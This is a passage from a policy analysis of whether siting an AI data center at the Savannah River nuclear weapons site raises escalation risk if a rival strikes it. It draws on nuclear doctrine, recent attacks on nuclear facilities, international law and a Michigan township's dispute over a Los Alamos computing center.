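Events at other sites would be better evidence of whether an attack on the US arsenal had begun. A country that wanted to disarm the United States would start with the weapons the US could use to retaliate, such as the missile submarines based at Kings Bay in Georgia, about 170 miles south of Savannah River, or the missile silos on the northern plains. If nothing had happened there, US officers would have little reason to think that such an attack was under way.

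This is reassuring about a single strike in peacetime, but a large war would be more confusing, because the rival might already have attacked satellites and radars that help US forces fight. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" when the systems also serve nuclear command and the damage to that role is a side effect. An official who had just seen warning satellites fail might draw a much worse conclusion from explosions at a nuclear weapons site. Talmadge's point about Beijing adding up its losses would apply to Washington too.

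A cyberattack could lead to the same mistake, but more slowly. Acton and his co-authors warn that investigators can confuse code meant for spying with code meant for sabotage. If investigators found a foreign intruder in equipment that supplied both the data center and the tritium plant, they might need weeks to work out which one was the target. The delay would probably do little harm, since nobody would feel they had to act that day.

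The danger would be greater if the data center did military work. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington research organization CNAS, includes the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks among its main concerns. It argues that the risk depends partly on whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure. Suppose the Pentagon used the Savannah River computers to find mobile missile launchers in satellite images, with no backup elsewhere. Destroying the computers would weaken the Pentagon's ability to limit damage in a nuclear war, and US leaders might think they had only hours to act. The attack would then fit Acton's theory closely, and the tritium calculation would be irrelevant.

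No such plan is public. The US government may also be losing interest in damage limitation. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) describes an NBC News report that the government's review of nuclear strategy would give that mission less emphasis.

But some people inside the weapons program want to bring advanced AI much closer to it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, says NNSA's laboratories should form closer partnerships with AI companies and use their best models for national security work. It suggests that strategic advantage might soon depend less on scarce experts and more on abundant compute. A president who agreed might consider a large data center part of the country's deterrent wherever it stood, and could see its destruction as a strategic attack without misreading anything.

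### Damage to the weapons work, or a radioactive release

An attacker could also hit the tritium plant by accident. Jamming can send a drone miles off course, air defenses can scatter debris, and an attacker working from poor maps could choose the wrong building. A strike that landed nearby damaged one of the Amazon data centers in the Gulf. A cruise missile aimed at a data center five miles away would be unlikely to stray as far as the plant, because modern ones usually land within yards of their targets.

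In this case US officials would be right about the damage and could be wrong only about whether the attacker intended it. They would know within minutes that something had hit the plant, but might need days or weeks to learn how much equipment they had lost. The best evidence of intent would be where the other weapons landed. If nineteen drones hit the data center and one hit the tritium plant, an accident would be plausible. If the attacker fired only one missile, officials would have little evidence besides the attacker's word.

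The loss of equipment would not force a quick decision, but a radioactive release might. Tritium gas disperses quickly in open air and is fairly hard for the body to absorb, but in a fire it turns into radioactive water vapor, which people absorb much more easily. A release could also come from outside the plant. The Savannah River Site says it manages surplus weapons-grade material and radioactive liquid waste, and the data center may eventually have its own reactor.

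The first public news could be of an explosion at a nuclear weapons site, with monitors detecting radiation. Some people would conclude that a nuclear weapon had gone off, or that the attacker had packed radioactive material into a conventional one. Experts could quickly rule out a nuclear explosion, because there would have been no flash and the air would not contain the mixture of short-lived radioactive substances that such an explosion produces. But identifying the source of the radioactive material could take a day or more. By then the government might have ordered an evacuation, and the president would be under pressure to say how the United States would respond.

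Distance is a good protection against this kind of accident. Five miles is probably enough for most weapons. Half a mile might not be.

### Leaders who feel bound to hit back

US leaders could also escalate even if they understood the attack perfectly. By the next day they might know that the missiles were conventional, that the attacker wanted to destroy the computers and that the tritium plant was intact. But they and everyone else would also know that a foreign country had bombed a US nuclear weapons site.

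There would be no mistake to correct, but a low death toll, an apology or a few days' delay might calm the situation. The slow decay of tritium would help, because nobody could claim that the delay would leave the country defenseless.

The pressure to respond harshly would be political. A president might fear that a mild response would invite attacks on other nuclear sites or make allies doubt American protection. If the Energy Secretary had already designated the data center a critical defense facility, officials would find it harder to describe the damage as just a commercial loss.

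This danger does not depend on how quickly the arsenal would suffer, so the tritium calculation does not reduce it. It could also arise even if officials identified everything correctly. But feeling bound to respond harshly is far from feeling bound to use a nuclear weapon. The United States could bomb the base that launched the attack, sink ships or shut down the attacker's own data centers. Using a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed country in retaliation for a wrecked data center would risk American cities for very little gain. Kroenig and Massa ask why any leader would deliberately choose this, and it is hard to find a reason in this case.

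### What Washington has threatened

What a president feels bound to do depends partly on what the government has said publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons (its declaratory policy). In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. These included attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, on nuclear forces, and on the systems that command those forces or warn of an attack.

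Weapons plants were not among the examples, but the administration said the list was incomplete. A lawyer in the White House could argue that a data center was civilian infrastructure and that a tritium plant was part of the nuclear force. The lawyer would have a harder time arguing that the loss of one gigawatt of compute, with few deaths, was "significant" enough to be an extreme circumstance.

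In 2022, the Biden administration used somewhat narrower language, saying nuclear weapons would deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (quoted in The Blaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*). A strike that destroyed only the data center would probably fall outside that range. It is less clear whether a strike that wrecked the tritium plant and forced people in Augusta to evacuate would. Both policies allowed the United States to use nuclear weapons first but did not commit it to doing so.

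The second Trump administration has not published its own posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he thought the first Trump term's declaratory policy was "very good". In August, Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) took this as confirmation that the United States would still consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack.

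Such policies are usually vague on purpose. In March 2026, President Macron said openly that France's red lines "are not clear" and cannot be. Vagueness may keep a rival well away from a red line, but it would not help the rival work out whether striking a data center at Savannah River would cross it.

Threats can also be too extreme to be believable. Acton thought the 2018 threat of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on command systems was disproportionate, and that rivals might dismiss it as bluster. A threat to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on a tritium plant would be even less convincing, since losing the plant would do much less immediate harm.

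The Pentagon's current review could make a small nuclear response easier to order. Colby said it would look at "rationally employable, limited options", and Liang expects that to mean more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons. Correll said the aim was to make adversaries less willing to use such weapons. That may work, but having more small nuclear weapons to choose from would also give a president more ways to answer a non-nuclear attack with a nuclear one. Neither official made clear whether the new weapons were for starting a nuclear exchange or only for responding to one.

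### When the retaliation reaches the other side's nuclear forces

A conventional US response is much more likely than a nuclear one, and it might be the most dangerous part of the sequence. The forces that attacked Savannah River would be obvious targets, and in Russia and China many of those forces are entangled with nuclear weapons. The theories of Posen and Talmadge would then apply in full to the original attacker, which would be the country under pressure to use nuclear weapons.

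If Russia had used bombers in the strike, the United States might attack their bases. Acton reports that Russia has no aircraft reserved for nuclear operations, so the bombers that carry its conventional cruise missiles are also part of its nuclear force. Acton and his co-authors thought that Russia might respond to such losses by dispersing its mobile missiles or issuing nuclear threats. In extreme circumstances, they thought, it might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping its attacks.

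If China had used submarines for the strike, the US Navy would hunt them. Talmadge points out that Chinese attack submarines protect the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles, and that both kinds receive orders through the same transmitters on shore. If US forces destroyed the transmitters to stop orders from reaching more attack submarines, they would also cut off the missile submarines.

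China may have less time to interpret such an attack than it once did. It used to plan to absorb a nuclear strike before responding, but it has been improving its ability to launch on early warning. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that the Chinese military's emphasis on reacting faster creates more opportunities for false alarms and unintended escalation.

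Russia has said more than China or the United States about what might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov signaled a change of policy in September 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*. President Putin approved a revised doctrine that November. One of its conditions for nuclear use is an attack on critical state or military facilities that would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces.

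That condition is about how the attack would affect Russia's ability to retaliate. A conventional strike on Russia's own tritium plant would probably not meet it, for the same reason that losing Savannah River would not stop a US response. A strike on a command center, a warning radar or a bomber base might meet it. The US phrase "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" does not include this condition, so on this point US policy is less restrictive than Russia's.

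Russia's doctrine is broader in other respects. It allows nuclear use after reliable warning that many aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched and are crossing the Russian border, or if a conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. A large US air raid on Russia in reply to the bombing of Savannah River could easily meet the first condition. The doctrine also lists attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities among the dangers that Russia's deterrent should prevent, though not among the conditions for nuclear use.

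Russia has not always acted on these conditions. Ukrainian drones hit some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, seven months after Putin approved the doctrine, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This supports Kroenig and Massa's view that leaders under this kind of pressure find other options. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to think a nuclear strike was about to follow. They could not be as sure of that after an attack by the United States.

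## Have states held back from attacking nuclear sites?

If attackers usually left nuclear sites alone, putting a data center at Savannah River rather than elsewhere would lower the chance that a rival attacks the compute (*p*). If countries usually responded to attacks on their nuclear sites without using nuclear weapons, the chance that an attack leads to nuclear use (*q*) would probably be fairly low.

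States show little sign of a general taboo against attacking nuclear sites. Since 2022, attackers have hit or fired near power reactors, uranium enrichment plants, nuclear-capable bombers, early-warning radars and a factory that makes nuclear missiles. None of these attacks has led to the use of nuclear weapons.

The table lists the main cases, including one from 1991. The most useful are those in which the attacked state had nuclear weapons, since the others could not have responded with them.

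| Date | Attacker | Target | Means | Did the victim have nuclear weapons? | Stated reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | Iraq | Israel's nuclear center near Dimona (missed) | Ballistic missiles | Yes, undeclared | To hit the reactor | No military retaliation |
| Since March 2022 | Russia at first; later attacks disputed | Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, Ukraine | Ground assault, shelling, drones | Ukraine no; Russia, which now holds the plant, yes | Each side blames the other for later attacks | Diplomatic protests |
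| May 2024 | Ukraine | Russian early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk | Drones | Yes | The radars watched Ukrainian forces | Warning of an "asymmetrical response" |
| May 2025 | India | Pakistani air bases, one near the nuclear command's headquarters | Missiles | Yes | Retaliation for Pakistani attacks | Missile and drone strikes, then a ceasefire |
| June 2025 | Ukraine | Russian strategic bombers at five bases | Drones launched from trucks | Yes | The bombers were attacking Ukraine | Large conventional strikes |
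| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz | Bombs and missiles | No | To stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons | Missiles fired at Israel and a US base in Qatar |
| February 2026 | Ukraine | Votkinsk missile plant, Russia | Cruise missiles | Yes | The plant makes missiles for Russia's forces | No nuclear response |
| March 2026 | Nobody claimed it; Israel denied it | Natanz | Unconfirmed | No | None | Missiles fired at Dimona and Arad |
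| March 2026 | Iran | The Israeli cities of Dimona and Arad, near the nuclear center | Ballistic missiles | Yes, undeclared | Retaliation for Natanz | Air strikes on Tehran |

### Russia's radars and bombers

In May 2024, Ukraine attacked radars that are part of the system that would warn Russia of incoming American nuclear missiles. Scholars of inadvertent escalation worry most about attacks on this kind of target. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir. The images also showed signs of fire at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory, but no damage to the radar there.

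A Ukrainian intelligence source said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, thought the military gain from attacking them was small. The Armavir radar could probably detect some of Ukraine's American-made ballistic missiles, but only over a small part of the war zone, and those missiles seemed to be getting through anyway. The Orsk radar was too far away to help Russia in the war.

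Ukraine interfered with Russia's nuclear warning system for a modest benefit at Armavir and no obvious benefit at Orsk. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, which makes a country more willing to take risks. But a tritium plant a few miles away would be unlikely to stop a rival in a similar position from attacking a valuable data center.

Russia's deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical response", and the United States told Ukraine it was concerned. Acton thought Russia was more likely to make nuclear threats or raise its alert level than to use a nuclear weapon. He also worried that Russian leaders would suspect the United States of ordering the strikes. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, had already speculated publicly about this.

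A year later, Ukraine attacked the bombers themselves. Its security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near five air bases, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*. Russia had been using these nuclear-capable bombers to attack Ukraine with conventional weapons. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Kyiv attacked even though Moscow had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response.

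Mark Massa, Kroenig's co-author on the 2021 study of dual-capable weapons, argued in an Atlantic Council commentary that the attack showed how much analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation. He made an exception for attacks that could destroy a large part of a country's arsenal. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, was less reassured because bombers matter less to Russia's ability to retaliate than missile silos or submarines do, and an attack on silos or submarines might bring a very different response. He worried that Ukraine would take the lack of nuclear escalation as permission to go further.

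Gough also noted that early reports exaggerated the damage. Ukraine claimed about 40 aircraft. Analysts at Jane's, a defense intelligence company, confirmed that at least 22 were destroyed or heavily damaged, and Gough put the number hit at around 15. Russian officials played the damage down. US officials might find that harder after an attack on Savannah River, because reporters and local residents would quickly post pictures of the smoke.

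Specialists may underestimate how willing countries are to make such attacks. In February 2025, Gough's organization, the Open Nuclear Network, asked about 15 of them how likely it was that, by the end of 2026, Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian missile or launcher that could deliver nuclear weapons. They put the chance at 23 percent. Something very similar happened within four months.

### A factory for both kinds of missile

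The closest case to co-location in this record is the Votkinsk plant, which Ukraine hit with Flamingo cruise missiles on the night of February 20, 2026. It is more than 870 miles from Ukraine (Oelofse, 2026, *Ukraine strikes missile plant deep inside Russia*). Ukraine's General Staff said the plant makes Yars and Bulava missiles, which carry Russia's nuclear warheads on land and at sea, as well as the shorter-range Iskander missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine (Petrenko, 2026, *Ukrainian Flamingo missiles hit Russian plant making Kinzhal and Oreshnik missiles*).

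Ukraine was probably targeting the shorter-range missiles. It was short of the Patriot interceptors that can shoot them down, so it made sense to destroy them in the factory, according to The Maritime Executive's *Long-Range Ukrainian Strike Hits ICBM Plant 800 Miles Inside Russia*. The nuclear work at the same site did not stop Ukraine from attacking. A rival that wanted to destroy the computers at Savannah River would face much the same choice about whether to attack a site that also does nuclear work.

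The case is also mildly reassuring about what follows such a strike. Losing Votkinsk, like losing the tritium plant, would not have immediately reduced the number of nuclear missiles ready to fire. But there was little public evidence of how much damage the strike did, so the case is a poor test of how Russia would react to losing the plant.

### Sarov

The nuclear center at Sarov, about 220 miles east of Moscow, is the closest Russian match to the American weapons sites. It is Russia's main center for designing nuclear weapons and also does some production work. No Ukrainian attack on it appears to have been confirmed.

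Ukraine's drones have been able to reach Russian nuclear weapons sites for some time. In August 2025 they hit a factory in Arzamas, about 40 miles from Sarov, that makes cruise missile parts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *1 killed, 2 injured as drones strike aerospace plant*. In April 2026, drones reached Yekaterinburg and Chelyabinsk in the Urals, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Between those two cities lie Snezhinsk, home to Russia's other main weapons laboratory, and Ozersk, which has made plutonium and tritium for warheads. There was no report that the drones attacked either one.

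Ukraine might be holding back because it fears a nuclear response, a radioactive release or an angry reaction from Washington. Or it might simply have better uses for its drones, since destroying a warhead laboratory would not stop missile attacks on Kyiv. If the second explanation is right, being on a weapons site would not protect a data center, because the computers would be worth attacking in themselves.

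On the evening of December 3, 2026, an explosion killed five people at Sarov, the site of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory. The governor of the surrounding region said that more than 80 Ukrainian drones attacked it that night (Meduza, *Nuclear center in Sarov, in Russia's Nizhny Novgorod region, reports an incident*, 2026). For a few hours it was reasonable to wonder whether Ukraine had bombed the laboratory.

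Burdeina (2026) reported in the Ukrainian-language *Не співпадає по часу* that Russian war bloggers with large audiences began discussing a nuclear response. Some cited the risk of an environmental disaster, although that is not among the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine. One of the best known, Alexander Kots, wrote that a Ukrainian attack on Sarov would give Russia grounds for a nuclear strike on Ukraine and its Western partners. But he also noticed that the times of the explosion and the drone alert did not match. The explosion happened at about 9:40 p.m., according to h.ua's *Вибух боєприпасу в Саровському ядерному центрі* (2026), and the alert began at about 11 p.m.

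The center blamed a gunpowder charge that went off by itself in a workshop for conventional munitions, according to the Associated Press' *Blast at Russia's main nuclear arms research center kills 5* (2026). Russia told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that the explosion was unrelated to "any external influence or impact", according to The Insider's *Russia tells IAEA that incident which killed five at nuclear center* (2026). Ukraine denied any involvement.

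The center publicly explained the explosion within a day, and the talk of nuclear retaliation came from bloggers, not the government. This fits the earlier argument that staff on the ground could quickly correct a mistaken report from Savannah River. But a government that wanted to avoid pressure to retaliate might call a real attack an accident. Acton thought Moscow probably said so little about the radar strikes because it was embarrassed.

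### Missiles near Dimona

Israel's nuclear research center in the Negev desert probably produced the plutonium for the country's undeclared arsenal, so it is the closest match to Savannah River among the sites an enemy has openly threatened.

On March 21, 2026, hours after a strike on the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, Iranian missiles hit Dimona and Arad, the largest cities near Israel's nuclear research center, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes wounded at least 180 people in the two cities, according to Dutch Caribbean News. Headlines about a hit on "Dimona" were easy to misread because the center shares the city's name. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iranian missiles hit Dimona* places the damaged buildings about 17 kilometers (11 miles) from the center. The IAEA had no indication of damage to the center, and countries in the region detected no abnormal radiation, according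 to Ynet's *IAEA calls on Iran 'to exercise restraint' after Dimona strike*.

Al-Monitor's *Iran missile hits Israeli town* (2026) reported that Iran said it had targeted Dimona in retaliation for the attack on Natanz. Eleven miles would be a very large miss for one of Iran's newer missiles, so Iran probably held back from the nuclear research center, the most dangerous target, and aimed at the cities to show Israel that it could reach the center.

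Israel responded with air strikes on Tehran. Six days later it was striking Iran's nuclear facilities, and Iran promised that its retaliation would "no longer be an eye for an eye" (Gambrell and Rising, 2026, *Israel strikes Iran's nuclear facilities as Tehran vows retaliation*). The war had escalated but, as far as anyone outside the Israeli government can tell, had not come near the nuclear threshold.

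Israel had also held back from retaliating in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles toward Dimona and missed. The United States was pressing Israel to stay out of the Gulf War. In both wars Israel was far stronger than its attacker and did not need nuclear weapons to respond.

Iran answered an attack on a nuclear site with an attack near one, which suggests another way a conflict could escalate. If Russia bombed Savannah River, some people in Washington would want to bomb Sarov, and Russian leaders might not believe the United States would stop there.

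### India and Pakistan

The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is the only case in the table in which both sides had nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery for three days.

On May 10, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, a short distance from the headquarters of the organization that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The base had conventional military value because Pakistan used it for transport and refueling aircraft. But a Pakistani general could easily have taken the strike as a warning that India could hit the nuclear command next.

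Rumors also spread that India had hit the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts have long suspected that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons or parts. India's air force denied hitting the site, and the IAEA said it knew of no radiation release.

Pakistan struck back at Indian bases with conventional weapons, but its military also said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. The defense minister later denied that any meeting took place. The United States was already pressing both sides to stop, and they agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

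Of the cases that ended quietly, this one is the least reassuring, because the victim apparently sent a nuclear signal within hours of a conventional strike near a nuclear headquarters. Both governments wanted to end the conflict and had an outside power to help them do it. If the United States were one of the two countries fighting, it is unclear who would fill that role.

### Victims without nuclear weapons

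The attacks on Iran provide little evidence about *q*, because Iran had no nuclear weapons, but they do provide useful evidence about motive. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 because they feared what the sites would produce. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect attacks on AI projects for the same reason.

They also show how an attacker can disable a site without reaching its most important machines. At Natanz, Israel's first strikes destroyed the electrical equipment and emergency generators. According to Fortune (2025), Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said the underground centrifuge hall did not appear to have been hit but that the loss of power might have damaged it. A data center would be even easier to disable this way because it stands above ground.

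Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, Europe's largest, in March 2022 and has held it since. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of attacking it. In May 2026, Russia's state nuclear company said Ukraine had deliberately struck a turbine hall with a drone and torn a hole in the wall, according to Reuters' *Russia's Rosatom says Ukrainian drone struck Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). Three days later, the Delegation of the Russian Federation to the Vienna Negotiations complained to a European security body in *Attack on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

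On June 7, the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) accused Russia of hitting a building at a storage facility for spent nuclear fuel. Nothing shows that this was retaliation, but the two incidents make it hard to conclude that either side treats nuclear sites as off limits.

Some strikes on power stations were probably accidental. In August 2025 a drone damaged a transformer at Russia's Kursk plant, forcing operators to halve one reactor's output, according to S&P Global (2025). The War Zone's *Russian Nuke Plant Latest To Suffer War-Inflicted Damage* describes a later hit on a cooling tower at Novovoronezh as also likely unintended, since Ukraine's campaign against Russian energy had been targeting oil and gas plants.

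### How much can six quiet outcomes show?

In six of the cases in the table, an attacker struck or fired at the nuclear forces, weapons work or nuclear headquarters area of a nuclear-armed country: the two near Dimona, the three in Russia outside Zaporizhzhia, and the Indian strikes on Pakistan. None led to nuclear use. If each attack had the same chance *q* of leading to nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of six quiet outcomes would be:

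(1 − *q*)^6

| Chance of nuclear use after each attack | Chance of six quiet outcomes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 74% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 39% | 5% |

So the record is good evidence that such attacks don't usually lead to nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence against a 20 percent risk per attack, because at that risk six attacks would still all pass without nuclear war about a quarter of the time. Six cases can barely distinguish the 5 percent and 20 percent risks in the earlier invented example.

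Even this calculation gives the cases too much weight, because they are not independent. Three of them involve the same two countries in the same war, and Russian leaders' decisions in 2024 probably influenced what Ukraine dared to do in 2025.

The attackers also chose their targets, so if Ukraine thought that attacking a missile silo or warhead store was too dangerous, that attack never happened and is not in the table. The six quiet outcomes therefore come from attacks that the attackers had judged fairly safe. A rival deciding whether to bomb Savannah River would make the same kind of judgment, so the record may be a reasonable guide if the rival is calm, but it is a poor one if the rival thinks it is about to lose everything.

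Attacks that leaders considered and rejected rarely leave a record. One exception dates from 1969, when the Soviet Union and China were fighting on their border and both had nuclear weapons. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union never carried out the attack. Fear of Chinese retaliation may have been one reason, but American disapproval and the prospect of a long war with a huge country may also have contributed.

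No great power has bombed another's homeland in the nuclear age, and it is unclear which way this biases the record. When Ukraine hits a Russian bomber base, Russian leaders have time to think because they don't have to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike will follow. But they could also use a nuclear weapon against Ukraine without facing Ukrainian nuclear retaliation. A US president responding to a Russian attack would have more to fear from waiting than Russian leaders do, and much more to fear from escalating.

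### What the law protects

The main legal rule about attacking nuclear sites is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the two-part test for military objectives. The article prohibits attacks on dams, dikes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even if they are military objectives, when the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses.

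Article 56 covers nuclear power stations but no other nuclear facilities, such as enrichment plants, plutonium plants, tritium facilities or warhead factories. It would therefore not protect the weapons work at Savannah River or the old plants at Paducah and Portsmouth. Attackers would still have to follow the ordinary rules about civilian harm, including harm from a radioactive release.

Article 56 would protect a power reactor built for the data center. It also forbids attacks on military objectives "at or in the vicinity" of a power station if the attacks could cause a dangerous release, so even a data center that had become a military objective might gain some protection from being beside a reactor.

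A reactor loses that protection if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A reactor that ran computers for the Pentagon might meet the first condition. It would be less likely to meet the second, because an attacker could cut the power lines or bomb the data center instead, as long as that did not endanger the reactor.

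The treaty's rules might not apply in a war with the United States. Russia and China have joined the treaty, but it binds members only toward each other and toward countries that accept and apply its rules. The United States has neither joined nor accepted the rules, and it objects to parts of Article 56. Even between members, the treaty has not kept nuclear sites from being hit. Russia and Ukraine both belong to it, and drones have hit the Zaporizhzhia plant. Salon's *AI data center push is fueling new nuclear threat* adds that the IAEA has no real means of enforcement when a country at war decides that a nuclear plant is a legitimate target.

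In an agreement signed on December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan each promised not to take any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers power and research reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and places that store significant quantities of radioactive material. Unlike Article 56, it therefore protects plants that make material for bombs.

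The two governments have exchanged lists of these sites and their coordinates every January 1 since 1992, including in January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting. Each country decides what to put on its list, the lists are secret, and nobody inspects the sites to check that the lists are accurate. An air base near a nuclear headquarters is presumably not on the list, so the Indian strike on Nur Khan probably did not break the agreement.

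Neither country is known to have attacked a listed site in 2025. The agreement may have helped, though both sides also had good reason to avoid spreading radioactive material near their own territory. The agreement's most useful feature is probably the exchange of coordinates, because a country that has them cannot easily claim it hit a listed plant by mistake.

The United States has no such agreement with Russia or China. If it negotiated one, it would have to decide whether to count a data center at Savannah River as part of the protected site. Including the data center would give it some protection, but a rival worried about American AI would probably refuse to sign. Excluding it would give the rival the tritium plant's coordinates and imply that the agreement didn't cover the data center a few miles away.

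## Is the risk higher than if the same compute stood elsewhere?

A university and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan to put weapons-related computing in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, a civilian community that has no warheads, plutonium or tritium. This is the reverse of the plan for Savannah River, where a company would put commercial computers on a site that does weapons work. Township officials think the Michigan plan would make their community a target, and one of them has asked why the computers can't go on a nuclear weapons site instead.

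### The dispute in Ypsilanti Township

The center would cost $1.25 billion and stand on a 124-acre tract near the Huron River, with 20 more acres for an electrical substation. It would start at 50 megawatts and might grow to 100, a tenth of what Amentum plans at Savannah River. The University of Michigan describes a federal building of 240,000 square feet, with room for classified research, and an academic building of about 50,000 square feet.

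*What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (Rohde, 2026) reports that officials of both institutions have confirmed that the center will mostly do classified nuclear weapons research. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its laboratories use supercomputers to simulate how warheads behave. A Los Alamos spokesperson said the center would also support research on plutonium pits (Salem, 2026, *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research*).

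The university's regents voted seven to one on November 19, 2026, to approve $785 million in construction costs. The weapons part of the project is still uncertain. *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) quotes a Los Alamos spokesperson who said the classified center was not in NNSA's budget plans for the coming years.

The township's attorney, Douglas Winters, told the board in March 2026 that the project put a "big bulls eye target" on the township. 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter* reports that he called Los Alamos a high-value target because of its weapons work and said supercomputers become targets because they are a source of power. He pointed to the Iranian drones that had just disabled Amazon's servers in the Gulf, and doubted that the US military could stop drones at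 home.

The Amazon strikes are good evidence that a country at war may attack data centers, but they provide little evidence that weapons research attracts attacks, since nobody has shown that the Amazon buildings were used for such research.

On March 31 the board voted unanimously to oppose a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township. In the resolution it called the center a "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk". Bridge Michigan's *Locals to U-M* quotes a draft in which the township warned of foreign adversaries, terrorists and "home grown" attackers, and of becoming a "potential target zone".

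The approved minutes date this vote to March 31, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Township Plans More Action Against Proposed Los Alamos Facility* (2026), though some accounts put it in June. The June 16 date appears to come only from Debbie Dingell, the area's representative in Congress, who wrote to the university and the laboratory that the board had voted that day and had cited the center's "designation" as a Tier 1 risk (Dingell, 2026). The chronology in Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information* lists no such vote in June. The board did meet on June 16, and 404 Media's *We Will Fight to Our Very Last Breath* describes a three-hour meeting at which members promised to resist the project, but it mentions no new resolution about targets.

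In under three months, a local board's description of the center as Tier 1 came to look like a government rating. On the day of the March vote, the township supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, argued that the center needed a more secure location because of its Tier 1 classification (Meerschaert, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township to vote on resolution opposing Los Alamos facility*). By June, Dingell was asking how the university would protect residents in view of "the project's classification". The university's president, Domenico Grasso, and the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, replied on July 10 that no state or federal agency had classified the center that way. Grasso (2026) explained that the phrase came from the township's own resolution and its attorney's letters. A foreign analyst reading American news could also mistake it for a government rating.

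The university also argues that the center is not a military installation, will hold no nuclear materials and will give no real-time support in a conflict. When it chose the site in August, it said the center would not be a "high value target risk" in a war, according to 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center by Passing a Moratorium*.

Grasso and Mason are right about where the label came from, but that doesn't settle whether the center would be a target. Russian and Chinese planners don't need an American agency's rating to choose their targets. The university also says that facilities handling sensitive information are at specialized federal sites rather than in university research environments. That is weak reassurance, because more than four-fifths of this center's floor space would be in the building with classified research.

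Stewart Prager, a Princeton physicist, and Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the township was unlikely to become a target when Epperson (2026) interviewed them for *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*. They were more worried that the computers would help the United States design new warheads and feed an arms race. Epperson doesn't give their reasons for thinking an attack unlikely, and both know more about weapons science than about Russian targeting.

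Their conclusion is still probably right. A rival afraid of American superintelligence would gain almost nothing by destroying 50 or 100 megawatts of compute. In a war, losing the center would delay warhead research by months or years but wouldn't affect any weapon already in service. And a country that wanted to cause a fall in the stock market could attack much bigger data centers instead.

The township's fear has some basis, though. In a 1979 civil defense study, Sullivan and colleagues assumed that a large Soviet attack might hit about 80 defense research facilities. From 1946 the university ran a mostly classified laboratory at nearby Willow Run airport, where researchers worked on missiles and radar. Soviet planners could have targeted it without the neighbors ever knowing.

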